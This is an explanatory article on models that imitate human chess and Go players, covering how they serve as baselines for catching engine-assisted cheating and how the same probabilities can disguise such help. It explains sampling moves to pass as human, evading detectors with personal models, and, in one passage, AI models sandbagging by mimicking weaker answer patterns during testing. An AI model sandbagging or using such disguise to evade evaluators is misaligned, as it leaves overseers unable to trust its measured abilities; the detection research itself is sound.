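# Models that imitate people, as baselines for detecting AI help and as tools for hiding it

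## What an imitation model is and how it can serve both sides

An imitation model is a computer model that predicts what a person would do in a given situation. It learns from records of what people did, such as chess players' moves or writers' sentences, and assigns a probability to each action a person might plausibly take next. Someone checking for AI help can compare a person's behaviour with these probabilities and notice when it is too good, or too odd, to be that person's own. Someone hiding AI help can draw actions from the same probabilities, one after another, to produce behaviour that passes for human.

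Much of the clearest evidence comes from chess. Huge numbers of people play it online, the sites record every move, and programs have long been far better at it than any person. These programs, called engines, are built to find the best move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) dates definitively superhuman chess to 2005. An engine's moves often differ from a person's, so a player who secretly copies one gains a great deal but may also leave traces.

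Chess measures skill with the Elo rating, a number that goes up when a player scores better than expected and down when the player scores worse. Only differences in rating matter. If a win counts 1 and a draw ½, the expected score of player A against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal players expect half the points, and a lead of 200 points brings an expected score of about 75%. Ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest people, though each federation or website has its own pool and the numbers do not carry over exactly. On Lichess, a free chess site whose public archive supplies the games for much of this research, the mean was 1525 in 2020, and a tenth of players stood above 2000. A Lichess player rated 1500 is an ordinary one.

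### Playing to win and predicting people

Finding the best chess move and predicting the move a person will make are different problems, and weakening an engine does not solve the second. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg made fifteen versions of Stockfish, the leading engine, that could look ahead only to a set depth, and counted how often each one chose the move a human had played. The stronger versions predicted people's moves better at almost every skill level, including among weak players. The mistakes a weakened engine makes are different from the ones people make. A network that learned from human games, the first version of a model called Maia, predicted human moves much better.

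Whether a network imitates people or plays as strongly as it can depends on whose moves it learns to reproduce, and hardly at all on its design. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a second network of identical design to predict the moves of human experts. The human-trained network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, got a similar split from one network design in chess. Trained on human games, the network picked the move the person played in 57.1% of positions. The same design, trained on games that an engine had played against itself, added more than 100 Elo points to one of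 the world's top engines.

That 57.1% is the model's move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which its most likely move is the one the person chose. It was the record in May 2026. By November, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) had reported a model that also accounts for time pressure and scored 1.34 percentage points higher than Monroe and colleagues' model on a different set of positions. Go has a counterpart, which *Matilda* (2026) describes as predicting human moves by strength and era.

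### One position, three numbers

In a chess position with three reasonable moves, an imitation model might give players rated 1500 a 60% chance of playing A, 30% of playing B and 10% of playing C, the engine's choice. For players rated 2400, it might put C at 50%. These figures are invented, but real models produce figures of this kind, and they vary with rating. *UniMaia* (2026) tracks the probabilities of the top five moves in sample positions and finds that they follow clear overall trends as the rating rises.

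The three numbers are a reference baseline, the behaviour to expect from an unaided person. An unaided 1500 player finds C one time in ten, so finding it once is no grounds for suspicion. But suppose the player meets twenty positions like this one and picks the engine's move in eight of them, where the baseline predicts two. If the twenty choices are independent, an honest player reaches eight or more in about one of every 2,400 sets of twenty.

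Counting engine moves throws away the difference between A and B. A fuller score multiplies together the probabilities the model gave to every move played, which yields the probability of the whole sequence. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so statisticians add logarithms instead. The log-probability of a move, in natural logarithms, is −0.51 for A, −1.20 for B and −2.30 for C. An honest 1500 player averages

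0.6 × (−0.51) + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.1 × (−2.30) ≈ −0.90

per move, while someone who copies the engine every time averages −2.30. Over many positions that gap becomes very hard to explain away. Notice, though, that someone who plays A every single time averages −0.51, a better fit than the honest player manages. Real people stray from the most popular move, so a long run without any straying is suspicious too, and a test that looks only for low scores would miss it.

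A false positive is an unaided person whom the test flags. At a rate of one in 2,400, a site that screens 100,000 honest players will flag about forty of them. The baseline may also be wrong for the player. A teenager who has improved quickly may still be rated 1500 while playing like a 2400. That player would find C about ten times in twenty, so finding it eight times would not be unusual.

The same three probabilities can also be used to imitate a 1500 player. A player could roll a ten-sided die and play A on one to six, B on seven to nine, and C on ten. Over many positions, this would produce moves in the same proportions as a 1500 player's, including the mistakes. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, no test of the moves alone could distinguish these moves from a real 1500 player's, however many games the tester collected. No model is exactly right, so in practice detection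 depends on how large its errors are and how many moves it takes to reveal them.

The program also has to choose its move by rolling the die, because if it always took the most likely move, it would play A every time and be stronger than the people it imitates. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report a similar effect. Each version of Maia plays above the level of the people it learned from, because it is designed to play the average move for that level. They compare the version for 1100-rated players to a committee of such players, whose individual blunders tend to cancel out.

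The example also helps interpret the record accuracy. Even a perfect imitation model would match the player's move only 60% of the time here, because the players themselves vary. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) object to move-matching accuracy for this reason in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*. A model that misses 43% of moves may still estimate the probability of each move almost correctly, and both the detector and the impostor depend on those probabilities.

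A cheat can gain from such a disguise by imitating a stronger player. *XGuardian* (2026), which describes a system for catching cheats in shooting games, argues that perfect mimicry defeats its own purpose, because a cheat who behaves exactly like a legitimate player also performs like one. Much of this holds in chess, where moves indistinguishable from a 1500 player's will win about as often as a 1500 player's. But the argument applies only to cheats who copy players of their own standard. Someone whose real strength is 1100, playing the moves of a model that faithfully imitates a 1500 player, would expect to score about 91% against other 1100s until their rating caught up.

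### Models of one person

The 60/30/10 split fits two different populations of 1500 players. Every player might choose C one time in ten, or one player in ten might have studied the idea behind C and always play it, while the other nine never do. A model of everyone at a skill level, given only the position and the rating, cannot distinguish these populations because both produce the same totals. For a player who has studied the idea, eight engine moves in twenty related positions is unremarkable, and the one-in-2,400 figure is wrong because it assumes independent choices.

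A model of that particular player would avoid the error. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, built such models for 400 Lichess players by training a version of Maia further on each player's games separately. The personal models matched their player's moves 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best skill-level model, but they needed many games. Accuracy rose from 52.8% to 58.0% for players with 40,000 games and fell from 52.7% to 49.7% for players with only 1,000.

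A gain of a few points was enough to identify people. The researchers took 100 games by one of the 400 players, ran all the personal models on them, and named the player whose model predicted the most moves correctly. They were right 98% of the time. Using only the player's blunders, they were right nearly 99% of the time, so people's errors are apparently more distinctive than their good moves. Openings help a lot, however. With ten games, and without the first fifteen moves by each side, the success rate was 11%, against 0.25% for guessing.

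They also worked out why a small edge suffices. Let a model predict a stranger's moves correctly with probability p and its own player's with probability p(1 + ε). With n players in the pool, the right model wins with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of moves m satisfies

m > (24/ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ)).

For 400 players, accuracies of 50% and 55% (so ε = 0.1) and a 90% chance of success, the bound is just under 20,000 moves. This is cautious, since a hundred games contain far fewer, but the bound is useful for showing how the number of moves required scales. Adding players raises the number only slightly, because n enters only through its logarithm, but halving ε quadruples it.

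Imitating an individual now takes less data. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapts a skill-level model, trained on whole rating bands, to a single player. Sogliuzzo and colleagues report that this can take as few as 20 games. The strongest players are harder to imitate. When Sogliuzzo and colleagues fitted a model to each of 16 champions, average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 45.5%. They adjusted only a small part of the network, so larger gains may be possible, but McIlroy-Young and Wang's group had also seen little gain in early attempts with grandmasters.

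That group wrote that a personal model will not help anyone play better than an engine would, but that cheaters could use one to get around detection systems. They thought the added temptation was small because models that imitate players at a given skill level were already available. Privacy also suffers. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) warns that people who want to stay anonymous would probably be surprised by how few games it takes to identify them.

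*Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) defines a mimetic model as one that learns from a specific person's data and can act as that person would in new situations, including when responding to others. The paper distinguishes four roles. The target is the person the model copies, the creator builds the model, the operator uses it, and the interactor deals with it, perhaps as an opponent or a spectator. Fidelity is how closely the model matches its target. One person can hold several roles. For example, a player who let a model of their own play choose the moves in a rated game would be both target and operator, and the deceived opponent would be the interactor.

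Deception is among the first concerns the paper raises: someone may believe they are dealing with a person when they are dealing with a model of that person. The paper largely sets this concern aside on the grounds that deceptive practices are already common, and spends most of its length on harms that remain when everybody knows which agents are models. In chess, its concern is unequal access, because a player who can rehearse against a model of the next opponent has an advantage over one who cannot. The paper does not discuss cheating with an engine.

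The nearest thing to it is their discussion of disclosure in email. They ask whether a message should carry a label if your model wrote it, and whether secretly setting the model to be more polite than you are is more deceptive than following advice on polite writing by hand. They leave both questions open. The second question also applies to chess if the model is set to play better than you, rather than to be more polite. This is a familiar kind of cheating, in which a player secretly uses a stronger version of their own style. The question is easier to answer for chess than for email because the rules of chess forbid outside help during a game, whether from a model or a friend.

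*Mimetic Models* also points out that a model that generates a person's behaviour can serve to predict it if someone runs the model and observes the output. McIlroy-Young and colleagues list this as a further privacy problem. For detection, this also means that the same model can serve as a disguise for AI help and as a baseline for detecting it, and that higher fidelity makes it better at both.

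### Board games, text and hidden ability

How far an imitation model favours either side depends on what the baseline is in each field and who else can use it. In board games, the baseline is the play of people at a known rating. Public archives hold enough games for outsiders to build this baseline, and Monroe and colleagues released their code and data publicly. In writing, a program that looks for machine-made text needs a baseline for how people write. Writers have no ratings, a sentence can continue in a great many ways, and the human texts that supply the baseline can also teach a language model to write less like a machine. People who test AI models have to consider that a model might be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. Their baseline is the pattern of right and wrong answers that an honest but weaker model, or a less able person, would give, and the model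 under test may itself be imitating that pattern.

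## How models predict human moves at each skill level

An imitation model for chess learns from individual moves in recorded games. Each training example contains a position, a few facts about the game, and the move the person played. One year of fast games on Lichess provides billions of examples.

### From a position to probabilities

Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues presented in May 2026, is a network trained on human games that follows the usual steps. Its input gives which of the twelve kinds of piece, if any, is on each of the 64 squares, for the current position and the seven before it. The input also includes both players' ratings.

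Recent moves help predict a person's next move because people follow plans, and their recent moves reveal those plans. Finding the best move, in principle, requires only the current position and a few details such as whether castling is still allowed. A small version of Maia-3 correctly predicted 54.0% of moves from the current position alone and 55.4% when also given seven earlier positions. The gain was largest for weaker players. Going back 31 positions did not improve accuracy further.

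The output is a probability for every legal move. Maia-3 computes these probabilities by scoring each pair of a starting square and a destination square, then converting the scores of the legal moves into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

The network is trained to predict the move the person played, whether or not it was a good one. For each example, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative log-probability the network gave to that move. It then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the penalty slightly smaller. Outside the opening, the same position rarely comes up twice, so the network has to generalize from similar ones.

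This penalty trains the network to match its probabilities to how often people play each move. If players in similar positions split 60/30/10 between three moves, the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.90, when the network also gives 60/30/10. The network therefore learns how often people make mistakes without anyone labelling them.

### Why looking ahead makes predictions worse

Engines get much of their strength from search. They try a move, the replies to it, and the answers to those replies, then evaluate the resulting positions. The original Maia took its network design from this kind of engine, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left out the search and used the network's output directly. Adding a small amount of search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, and searching more did not change it further.

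The likely reason is that people miss much of what a search finds. Suppose move A looks natural but loses a piece three moves later. A search finds the loss and shifts A's 60% probability to a safer move, while most players rated 1500 still play A. KataGo, a leading Go engine, has a network trained on human games. Its documentation, *Analysis Engine*, similarly explains that even a little search solves tactical problems that players of the chosen rank would miss, so the program plays too well for that rank.

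Strong players do calculate, so search can help predict their moves. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced a model called Allie and reported that search improved its predictions for players rated 2300 and above. Maia-3 later predicted moves better than Allie without any search, and its largest gains were among very strong players. A better-designed network can apparently capture some of what calculation contributes.

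### From nine networks to one dial

The original Maia, from 2020, was a set of nine networks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted Lichess games into bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, and trained one network on 12 million games from each band. Each network predicted moves most accurately near its own band, with peak accuracy ranging from 50.8% for the 1100 network to 52.9% for the 1900 network. Depth-limited versions of Stockfish matched 33 to 41% of human moves, and Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself, matched at most 46%. No version of either engine was similarly specific to one skill level.

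The nine networks also made very similar predictions. Even the 1100 and 1900 versions predicted the same move in 65% of positions. Most single moves are therefore weak evidence of a player's level, so a test of whether someone is playing above their rating has to use many moves.

Separate networks also make different errors. In one position, the 1500 network might predict the right move, the 1600 network a blunder, and the 1700 network the right move again. A baseline needs to be smoother, because what we expect of a player should not change abruptly when their rating goes from 1599 to 1600. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that receives the rating bands of the player and the opponent as input. The probability of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 1% of positions for the original networks and in still only 27% for Maia-2.

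Maia-2 put everyone rated above 2000 in one band. Allie removed the bands. It learns two lists of numbers, or vectors, one for a weak player and one for a strong player, and represents any rating between them as a mixture. For a rating k, the mixture is

e(k) = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k)/2500.

The mixture is all weak at a rating of 500, 60% weak and 40% strong at 1500, and all strong at 3000. Maia-3 uses the same method with endpoints at 0 and 5000, so its mixture for a 1500 player is 70% weak and 30% strong. Varying the mixture lets a single network predict what a 1500 and a 1700 player would each do in the same position.

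Zhang and colleagues considered giving every rating its own vector, but the network would then have had few games from which to learn each one, and no built-in indication that 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same. Tang and colleagues had worried that players' behaviour does not change linearly as ratings rise. In Zhang and colleagues' model, only the rating input changes linearly. The rest of the network can turn a small change in rating into a large change in the probability of a particular move.

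Published accuracies often come from different test games, so they are hard to compare. Monroe and colleagues listed results for one common set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes. The set leaves out opening moves and moves played after a clock had dropped below 30 seconds.

| Model | Parameters | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
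| Maia (2020), network nearest the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie (2024), without search | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie (2024), with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 79 million | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5's place in the table is surprising because, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, it had no special training in chess. But its training text probably included many game records, and it had far more parameters than any of the chess models.

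### Ranks, years and written descriptions

In July 2024, KataGo's developers released a network that predicts human Go moves at a chosen rank. Amateur ranks run from around 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. The release notes show an early version's predictions for one position at several ranks. At 20 kyu, it predicted that Black would simply follow White's last move. At 1 dan, it favoured moves that make good local shape. At 9 dan, it predicted a move at a precise weak point, which analysis confirmed was one of the best moves on the board.

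The network also takes a year as input and can imitate professional play from any period back to 1800. KataGo's *Extra Networks* says it can predict handicap games too. The forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x* describes how its predictions for one opening move, the 3-3 invasion, change sharply between 2017 and 2018, when professionals were learning from engines. A move that would have looked like a machine's in 2015 could be normal for a person three years later, so using a baseline built on old games can lead to mistaking newly popular moves for outside help.

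The same announcement suggests estimating a player's rank by adding up the log-probabilities the network gives their moves at each rank and choosing the rank with the highest total. The developer was wary of letting a few very surprising moves decide the estimate, because the network's probabilities may be least reliable for those moves. When forum users objected to the release, the developer pointed out that human-like Go programs already existed. Crazy Stone and Zen had used networks that imitate people since about 2013.

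*UniMaia* lets users describe an opening or level of play in words instead of choosing a skill setting. It adds a language model that adjusts the move probabilities from a strong chess engine's network, leaving the network itself unchanged. On the blitz games from Allie's test set, with opening moves included, it matched 55.5% of human moves, compared with Allie's 56.4%. Small changes in wording can noticeably alter its play, which is a drawback because a baseline should give the same result for equivalent descriptions.

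### Thinking time, resignation and live games

Allie predicts chess moves much as a language model predicts text. It takes the sequence of moves so far and predicts the next item from a list of 1,968 possible moves. Resigning is one more item on the list, and a separate output predicts how many seconds a person would think before moving.

These extra outputs matter because a player who chose human-looking moves but always replied after exactly three seconds would still look odd. Allie's predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with people's actual times. The predictions tended to be too short, probably because most blitz moves take under five seconds, so low guesses are usually close. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where people resigned and in 0.1% of those where they played on.

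To test whether Allie plays at the strength it imitates, Zhang and colleagues had four versions of it and the original Maia play 7,483 blitz games on Lichess against 2,412 people. All but one of the five programs were set to match their opponent's rating. The researchers grouped opponents into 200-point Elo ranges and measured how far each program's results were from the level of the people it faced. The average gap was 146 points for Maia, 127 for Allie without search, 80 for a version that spread its search evenly over all moves, and 49 for a version that used the same total amount of search but searched longer where it predicted a person would think longer.

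All the players knew they were facing a program, so the games do not show that Allie can pass as a person. Many players liked it, but several complained of blunders late in the game and of long pauses when only one move made sense. The researchers proposed a blind test as future work.

### Three models on the same new games

On the original project page, ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, Allie's developers briefly describe its successor, Allie 2.0, as faster, significantly better, and able to handle every time limit used in online chess. Marcus (2026) gives more detailed results in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, which compares Allie 2.0 and Maia-3 with Marcus's own competing model, Chessbook-1.

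On 28,000 blitz positions spread evenly over seven rating bands, Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of the players' moves, while Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 each matched 57.3%. Marcus calls this a statistical tie. A version of Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched between 24% and 40%. The test games were all from September 2026, after the three models' training data ended.

The accuracy figures are easier to trust because Marcus's own model did not score highest. Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as Maia-3, but the extra parameters brought almost no improvement on blitz. Zhang and colleagues had already seen little benefit from doubling the size of the first Allie, which they attributed to the limited number of human games available.

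Another explanation, from Monroe and colleagues, is that weaker players are inconsistent, and accuracy on their moves seems to level off at around 50% however good the model is. Stronger players are more consistent but harder to model, so models have more room to improve. In Marcus's blitz test, all three models matched 47 to 49% of moves by players rated below 1000 and around 63% of moves by players rated above 2600.

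### The likeliest move and the right probabilities

Move-matching accuracy depends only on which move a model ranks first, so it can miss large errors in the probabilities that detection and disguise rely on. In the 60/30/10 position, a model that gives exactly the right probabilities and an overconfident one that gives 80%, 15% and 5% both rank A first, so both match 60% of moves.

A detector could reach very different conclusions using the correct probabilities than using the overconfident model's. Suppose an honest player picks C, the engine's move, at least five times in twenty such positions. Under the correct probabilities, the chance of this is one in 23. The overconfident model puts it at one in 390, which could be enough to start an investigation. An impostor who used the overconfident model would also leave evidence by playing A too often.

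Other scores use the probability the model gave to the move the person played. One is the plain average of those probabilities, which *UniMaia* reports as expected accuracy. Another is the geometric mean, which comes from averaging log-probabilities and converting the result back into a probability. The two can rank models in opposite orders:

| Score | Correct model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
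| Move-matching accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Plain average probability | 46% | 53% |
| Geometric mean probability | 41% | 37% |

Only the geometric mean gives the correct model the better score here. The plain average rises when a model exaggerates, and would reach 60% if the model put all its probability on A. This casts doubt on how *UniMaia* interprets the results of a version with extra training on clock times. The paper takes that version's better expected accuracy across its tests as a sign that the training made its probabilities more trustworthy, but the version could have achieved the same result just by putting more probability on its top moves. On a set of rapid games, which are longer than blitz, it matched fewer moves than Allie (54.9% against 56.0%) but had higher expected accuracy (44.3% against 43.5%).

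Marcus reports the geometric mean, which on blitz was 27.9% for Allie 2.0, 27.6% for Maia-3 and 27.3% for Chessbook-1. These small differences compound, so over 100 typical human moves, Allie 2.0 assigns the whole sequence about nine times the probability that Chessbook-1 does.

Maia-2's progress also looks much larger by this measure. Its average accuracy was less than two percentage points above that of the best original network, but perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean, fell from 4.67 to 4.07. Over 100 moves, that drop makes the combined probability of the moves people actually played nearly a million times higher.

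Like accuracy, the geometric mean cannot show how close a model's predictions are to the true probabilities of human moves. A real model's 28% reflects both the variation in people's play and the model's own errors, and nobody knows exactly how much is due to each. A user can tell from the score which of two models fits better, but not how many moves it would take to identify the better one as a machine.

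### Where the models still go wrong

Accuracy is a poor guide to playing strength. Allie matched 55.7% of moves without search and 55.9% with search, whether the search was spread evenly or guided by thinking time. Against opponents rated about 2500, however, it performed at 2136 without search, 2318 with evenly spread search and 2528 with search guided by thinking time. Marcus explains how this can happen. A model that puts 5% of its probability on strange blunders will play about two of them in a 40-move game, and a strong opponent will punish both, even though they barely affect the model's accuracy score.

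Models can play too strongly or too weakly for the rating they are set to imitate. Marcus found that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings and that Allie 2.0's strength drifts at both ends of the scale. On Marcus's own 100-point scale for matching strength, Chessbook-1 scored 81, Maia-3 56 and Allie 2.0 48. Allie 2.0 came last despite being the best at predicting moves, but Chessbook-1, which came first, is Marcus's own model. *UniMaia* drifts towards stronger play at very low ratings, where the underlying engine network seems to influence its moves. In Go, there is anecdotal evidence of a model playing too weakly. A beginner of about 20 to 18 kyu, writing in *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, reported routinely beating the human-trained network even when it was set to 10 kyu, but wondered whether the settings were wrong.

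If a model's playing strength drifts from its target rating, a player who relied on it at a 1500 setting might get results that do not fit that rating, even if each move looked human. Drift is also a problem for detectors, because a model that misses moves an unaided grandmaster would find makes honest grandmasters look suspicious.

Maia-3 also lacks information about time pressure, since it does not receive the clock as input and its training data leaves out everything after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds. Marcus also tested the models on 30,000 positions drawn from all rated games, a third of them from bullet games, which last only a minute or two per player. Chessbook-1 slightly outperformed Maia-3 on these positions, with the largest difference in bullet and in the final seconds. Allie 2.0 was about a point ahead of both at most ratings. However, it predicts thinking time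 separately from the move, so it cannot reflect that a person might find one move immediately and another only after thinking for a long time.

Slow games are harder to predict because most online chess is fast, which leaves fewer slow games to learn from. Zhang and colleagues name slower games as a limit of their method. Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1 cover longer games on Lichess, but patterns learned from online play may not carry over to in-person tournaments. *UniMaia* measured how well the first Allie predicts resignations, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Allie scored 0.64 on Lichess games and 0.09 on games played over a physical board.

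The training data may also contain the AI-assisted play that a detector is meant to find. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe the Lichess archive as almost entirely genuine human play, because the site has advanced measures against cheats, but they do not measure how much engine play remains. KataGo's documentation, by contrast, lists misreported ranks, players who deliberately hold their rank down, and cheating with AI as possible flaws in its data.

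A small amount of undetected cheating can distort the baseline. Suppose 2% of the moves recorded for 1500 players came from an engine. A model that fit this data perfectly would put C at 11.8% instead of 10%. Eight engine moves in twenty, which should happen by chance about once in 2,400 sets, would then seem to happen about once in 790. The model's baseline would include part of the cheating as normal play. The cheats left in the data are also likely to be the ones whose moves looked most human.

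## Spotting engine help by comparing moves with human play

During the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of getting help from an engine. Their evidence was that more than 80% of Kramnik's moves in the second game matched those of Rybka, the best engine at the time. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and a strong player, confirmed the figure. But as ChessBase (2022) recounts, he found that many of the matching moves were forced. Once he left those out, Kramnik's match rate was quite normal.

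Nearly everyone plays a forced move, such as taking back a queen, so matching the engine on one is not evidence of help. The number of forced moves varies from game to game, so no single match rate can separate honest games from assisted ones. A fair test has to estimate how likely an unaided person was to play the engine's move in each position.

### Regan's model

Regan went on to build a model that makes these estimates, and FIDE, the international chess federation, uses his work when it investigates cheating. The model starts with an engine's valuation of every legal move, measured in pawns. A value of +1.50 means that the player to move is about a pawn and a half ahead. If move i is worse than the best move by δ_i, its probability is

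p_i = p_1^E, where E = exp((δ_i/s)^c)

and p_1 is the probability of the best move. For the best move itself, δ is 0 and the exponent E is 1. For worse moves the exponent grows, and since p_1 is less than 1, the probability shrinks. The probabilities of all the legal moves must add up to 1, and this requirement determines p_1.

The other two letters, s and c, describe the player. Regan calls them sensitivity and consistency in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (2024). A player with a low s notices small differences between moves, as Regan says the former champion Anatoly Karpov did. A player with a high c, like Mikhail Tal, avoids large mistakes in complicated positions. A third parameter, h for "heave", is roughly the opposite of depth of thinking. The model also tracks how the value of each move changes as the engine looks further ahead.

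*Computer move?*, an explanation of the method by the economics consultancy Oxera, gives s ≈ 0.082 and c ≈ 0.515 for a player rated 2700. The formula gives the probabilities below for that player and for an invented weaker player, with s = 0.16 and c = 0.43, in a position with three moves. The calculation leaves out heave and Regan's rescaling of engine values.

| Move | Player rated 2700 | Weaker player |
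|---|---|---|
| Best | 68% | 60% |
| 0.1 pawns worse | 31% | 32% |
| 0.5 pawns worse | 0.8% | 8% |

The two players choose the best move almost equally often, but the weaker one makes the half-pawn mistake ten times as often. If both alternatives were three pawns worse, the strong player would find the best move 99% of the time and the weaker player 91%. The model therefore assigns a high probability to Kramnik matching the engine on his forced moves, so those matches don't count as evidence that he had help.

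Regan connected the parameters with ratings using in-person games played at slow time limits from 2010 to 2019. He set markers every 25 rating points from 1025 to 2825 and generally took games with both players within 10 points of a marker, with a wider selection at the extremes. An investigator can then look up the parameters for a player's rating and compute a probability for every move the player could have made.

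Adding up the probabilities of the engine's moves gives the number of matches to expect. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between this expectation and the actual count:

z = (matches − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p)).

If a player faces 250 positions and has a 50% chance of matching the engine in each, the expected number of matches is 125, with a standard deviation of about 7.9, so 153 matches would give z = 3.54. This calculation assumes that the choices are independent, but one plan can produce several moves in a game, so Regan corrects for this afterwards. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024), he reports checking the z-scores in millions of random trials with artificial "Frankenstein" players, to make sure that the scores follow a normal distribution at every rating.

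An investigator can also use the same model to estimate a rating from a player's moves, by finding the parameters that best fit the moves and converting them into what Regan calls an Intrinsic Performance Rating. A player rated 2300 whose moves fit a rating of 2700 has played unusually well, improved a lot since the rating was set, or had help.

### What a flag is worth

An honest player reaches z = 3.54 about once in 5,000 tests. The odds that a player with that score cheated also depend on how common cheating is, so they are not necessarily 5,000 to 1. Regan estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 online, with a higher rate among children.

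Imagine testing a million players and flagging everyone at or above z = 3.54. Assume, generously, that the test flags every cheat.

| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest players flagged | Chance that a flagged player cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 in 200 | 5,000 | 199 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 98% |
| 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 196 | 99% |

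The same score gives a 98% chance of guilt online, where 1 in 100 players cheat, but only a 50% chance at an in-person tournament, where 1 in 5,000 do. These figures assume that the test flags every cheat. No real test does, so the true chances are lower. If the test caught only one cheat in ten, they would fall to 83% online and 9% in person.

Other evidence can compensate for a lower score. According to Regan, FIDE accepts z = 2.50 when there is also evidence from the playing site. An honest player scores that high about once in 160 tests, so if 1 in 5,000 players cheat, the score alone would put the chance of guilt at about 3%. But if an arbiter catches a player with a phone in the toilets, and that alone puts the chance of guilt at 50%, the same score raises it to about 99%.

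Testing enormous numbers of games also flags honest players, even with a strict threshold. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the largest chess site's account of its own methods, reports that the site analysed about 20 million games a day in early 2025, or 40 million performances, since each game has two players. Oxera gives the usual threshold for Regan's test as z = 4.5, which an honest player should reach about once in 300,000 times. Applied to each performance separately, this threshold would flag about 130 honest ones every day.

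These numbers depend on the bell curve being accurate at its far end, and there is some evidence that it isn't. Oxera cites a 2015 analysis by Barnes and Hernandez-Castro of 120,000 games from before 2005, when cheating with an engine was close to impossible. Applying Regan's system to those games would have marked at least 92 players as suspicious. At a rate of 1 in 300,000, chance should have produced about one. The analysis may have used a looser threshold or a simpler version of the test, but otherwise the result is hard to reconcile with Regan's random trials. Those trials show that the z-scores are reliable when players behave as the model assumes, but real players may behave differently.

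Ratings can also be out of date. Official ratings froze during the pandemic while many young players kept improving, so when tournaments resumed, honest teenagers seemed to be playing far above their level. Regan says that estimating their true strength has been his main scientific role since then. He used a simple growth formula and revised it in October 2022 to avoid projecting too much growth beyond a rating of 2000. He has also said he lacks good studies of how young players' ratings normally develop.

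That gap became important in September 2022, when the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, withdrew from a tournament after losing to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann, whom he later accused of cheating. The World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is upholding integrity in chess* (2022) reported that Niemann had admitted to cheating in some online games but strongly denied ever doing so at a live tournament. Regan analysed two years of Niemann's games, online and in person, and found no reason to suspect him. Amateur investigators had pointed to Niemann's victory at the Capablanca Memorial, but Regan found that he had played about as accurately there as his rating predicted, while his opponents had played worse than their ratings predicted.

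A normal score is much weaker evidence of honest play than a very high score is of engine help. Oxera doubts that the method could detect occasional help to a top player, who needs very little. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) found that tests of move quality rarely catch someone who uses an engine for only a few moves per game.

### Which moves people find

Regan's model contains no information about the pieces or the board, so it gives two moves with the same engine value much the same probability, even if one is an obvious recapture and the other is a quiet retreat that hardly anyone would consider. An imitation model has learned from millions of games which of these moves people are more likely to play.

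The difference matters most when the best move is hard to see. Suppose a queen sacrifice wins and every other move is three pawns worse. In the calculation above, the weaker player finds the best move 91% of the time, because the formula treats a large gap in value as a sign that the move is forced. An imitation model might give the same player a 10% chance (an invented figure) of finding the sacrifice. The probability of finding five such moves in a row would be 62% under the first estimate and 1 in 100,000 under the second. Regan's actual model also tracks search depth, which may capture some of the difficulty, but he lists measuring difficulty better as one of the next things to work on.

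Regan left out chess knowledge on purpose. He accepts a small loss of power because a model with so few parameters gives scores that are easy to explain. This helps at a disciplinary hearing, where a player's career may depend on the result. It would be much harder to explain to a panel why a network with 79 million parameters gave a move a probability of 4% and not 12%.

Regan's model also has an advantage in the slow, in-person games that FIDE has to judge, because he fitted it to games of that kind. Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 only on online blitz, so its probabilities for a four-hour tournament game would be partly extrapolation. An imitation model seems better suited to the online sites, where cheating is also more common.

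*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes two ways to use a model of human play to detect engine help. A detector can compare a player's moves with those of people in general, or with the player's own past games, and look for systematic differences.

### Scoring the moves under each rating

The first approach can build on the method that KataGo's developer suggested for guessing a Go player's rank, which compares the total log-probability of the moves under each rating r:

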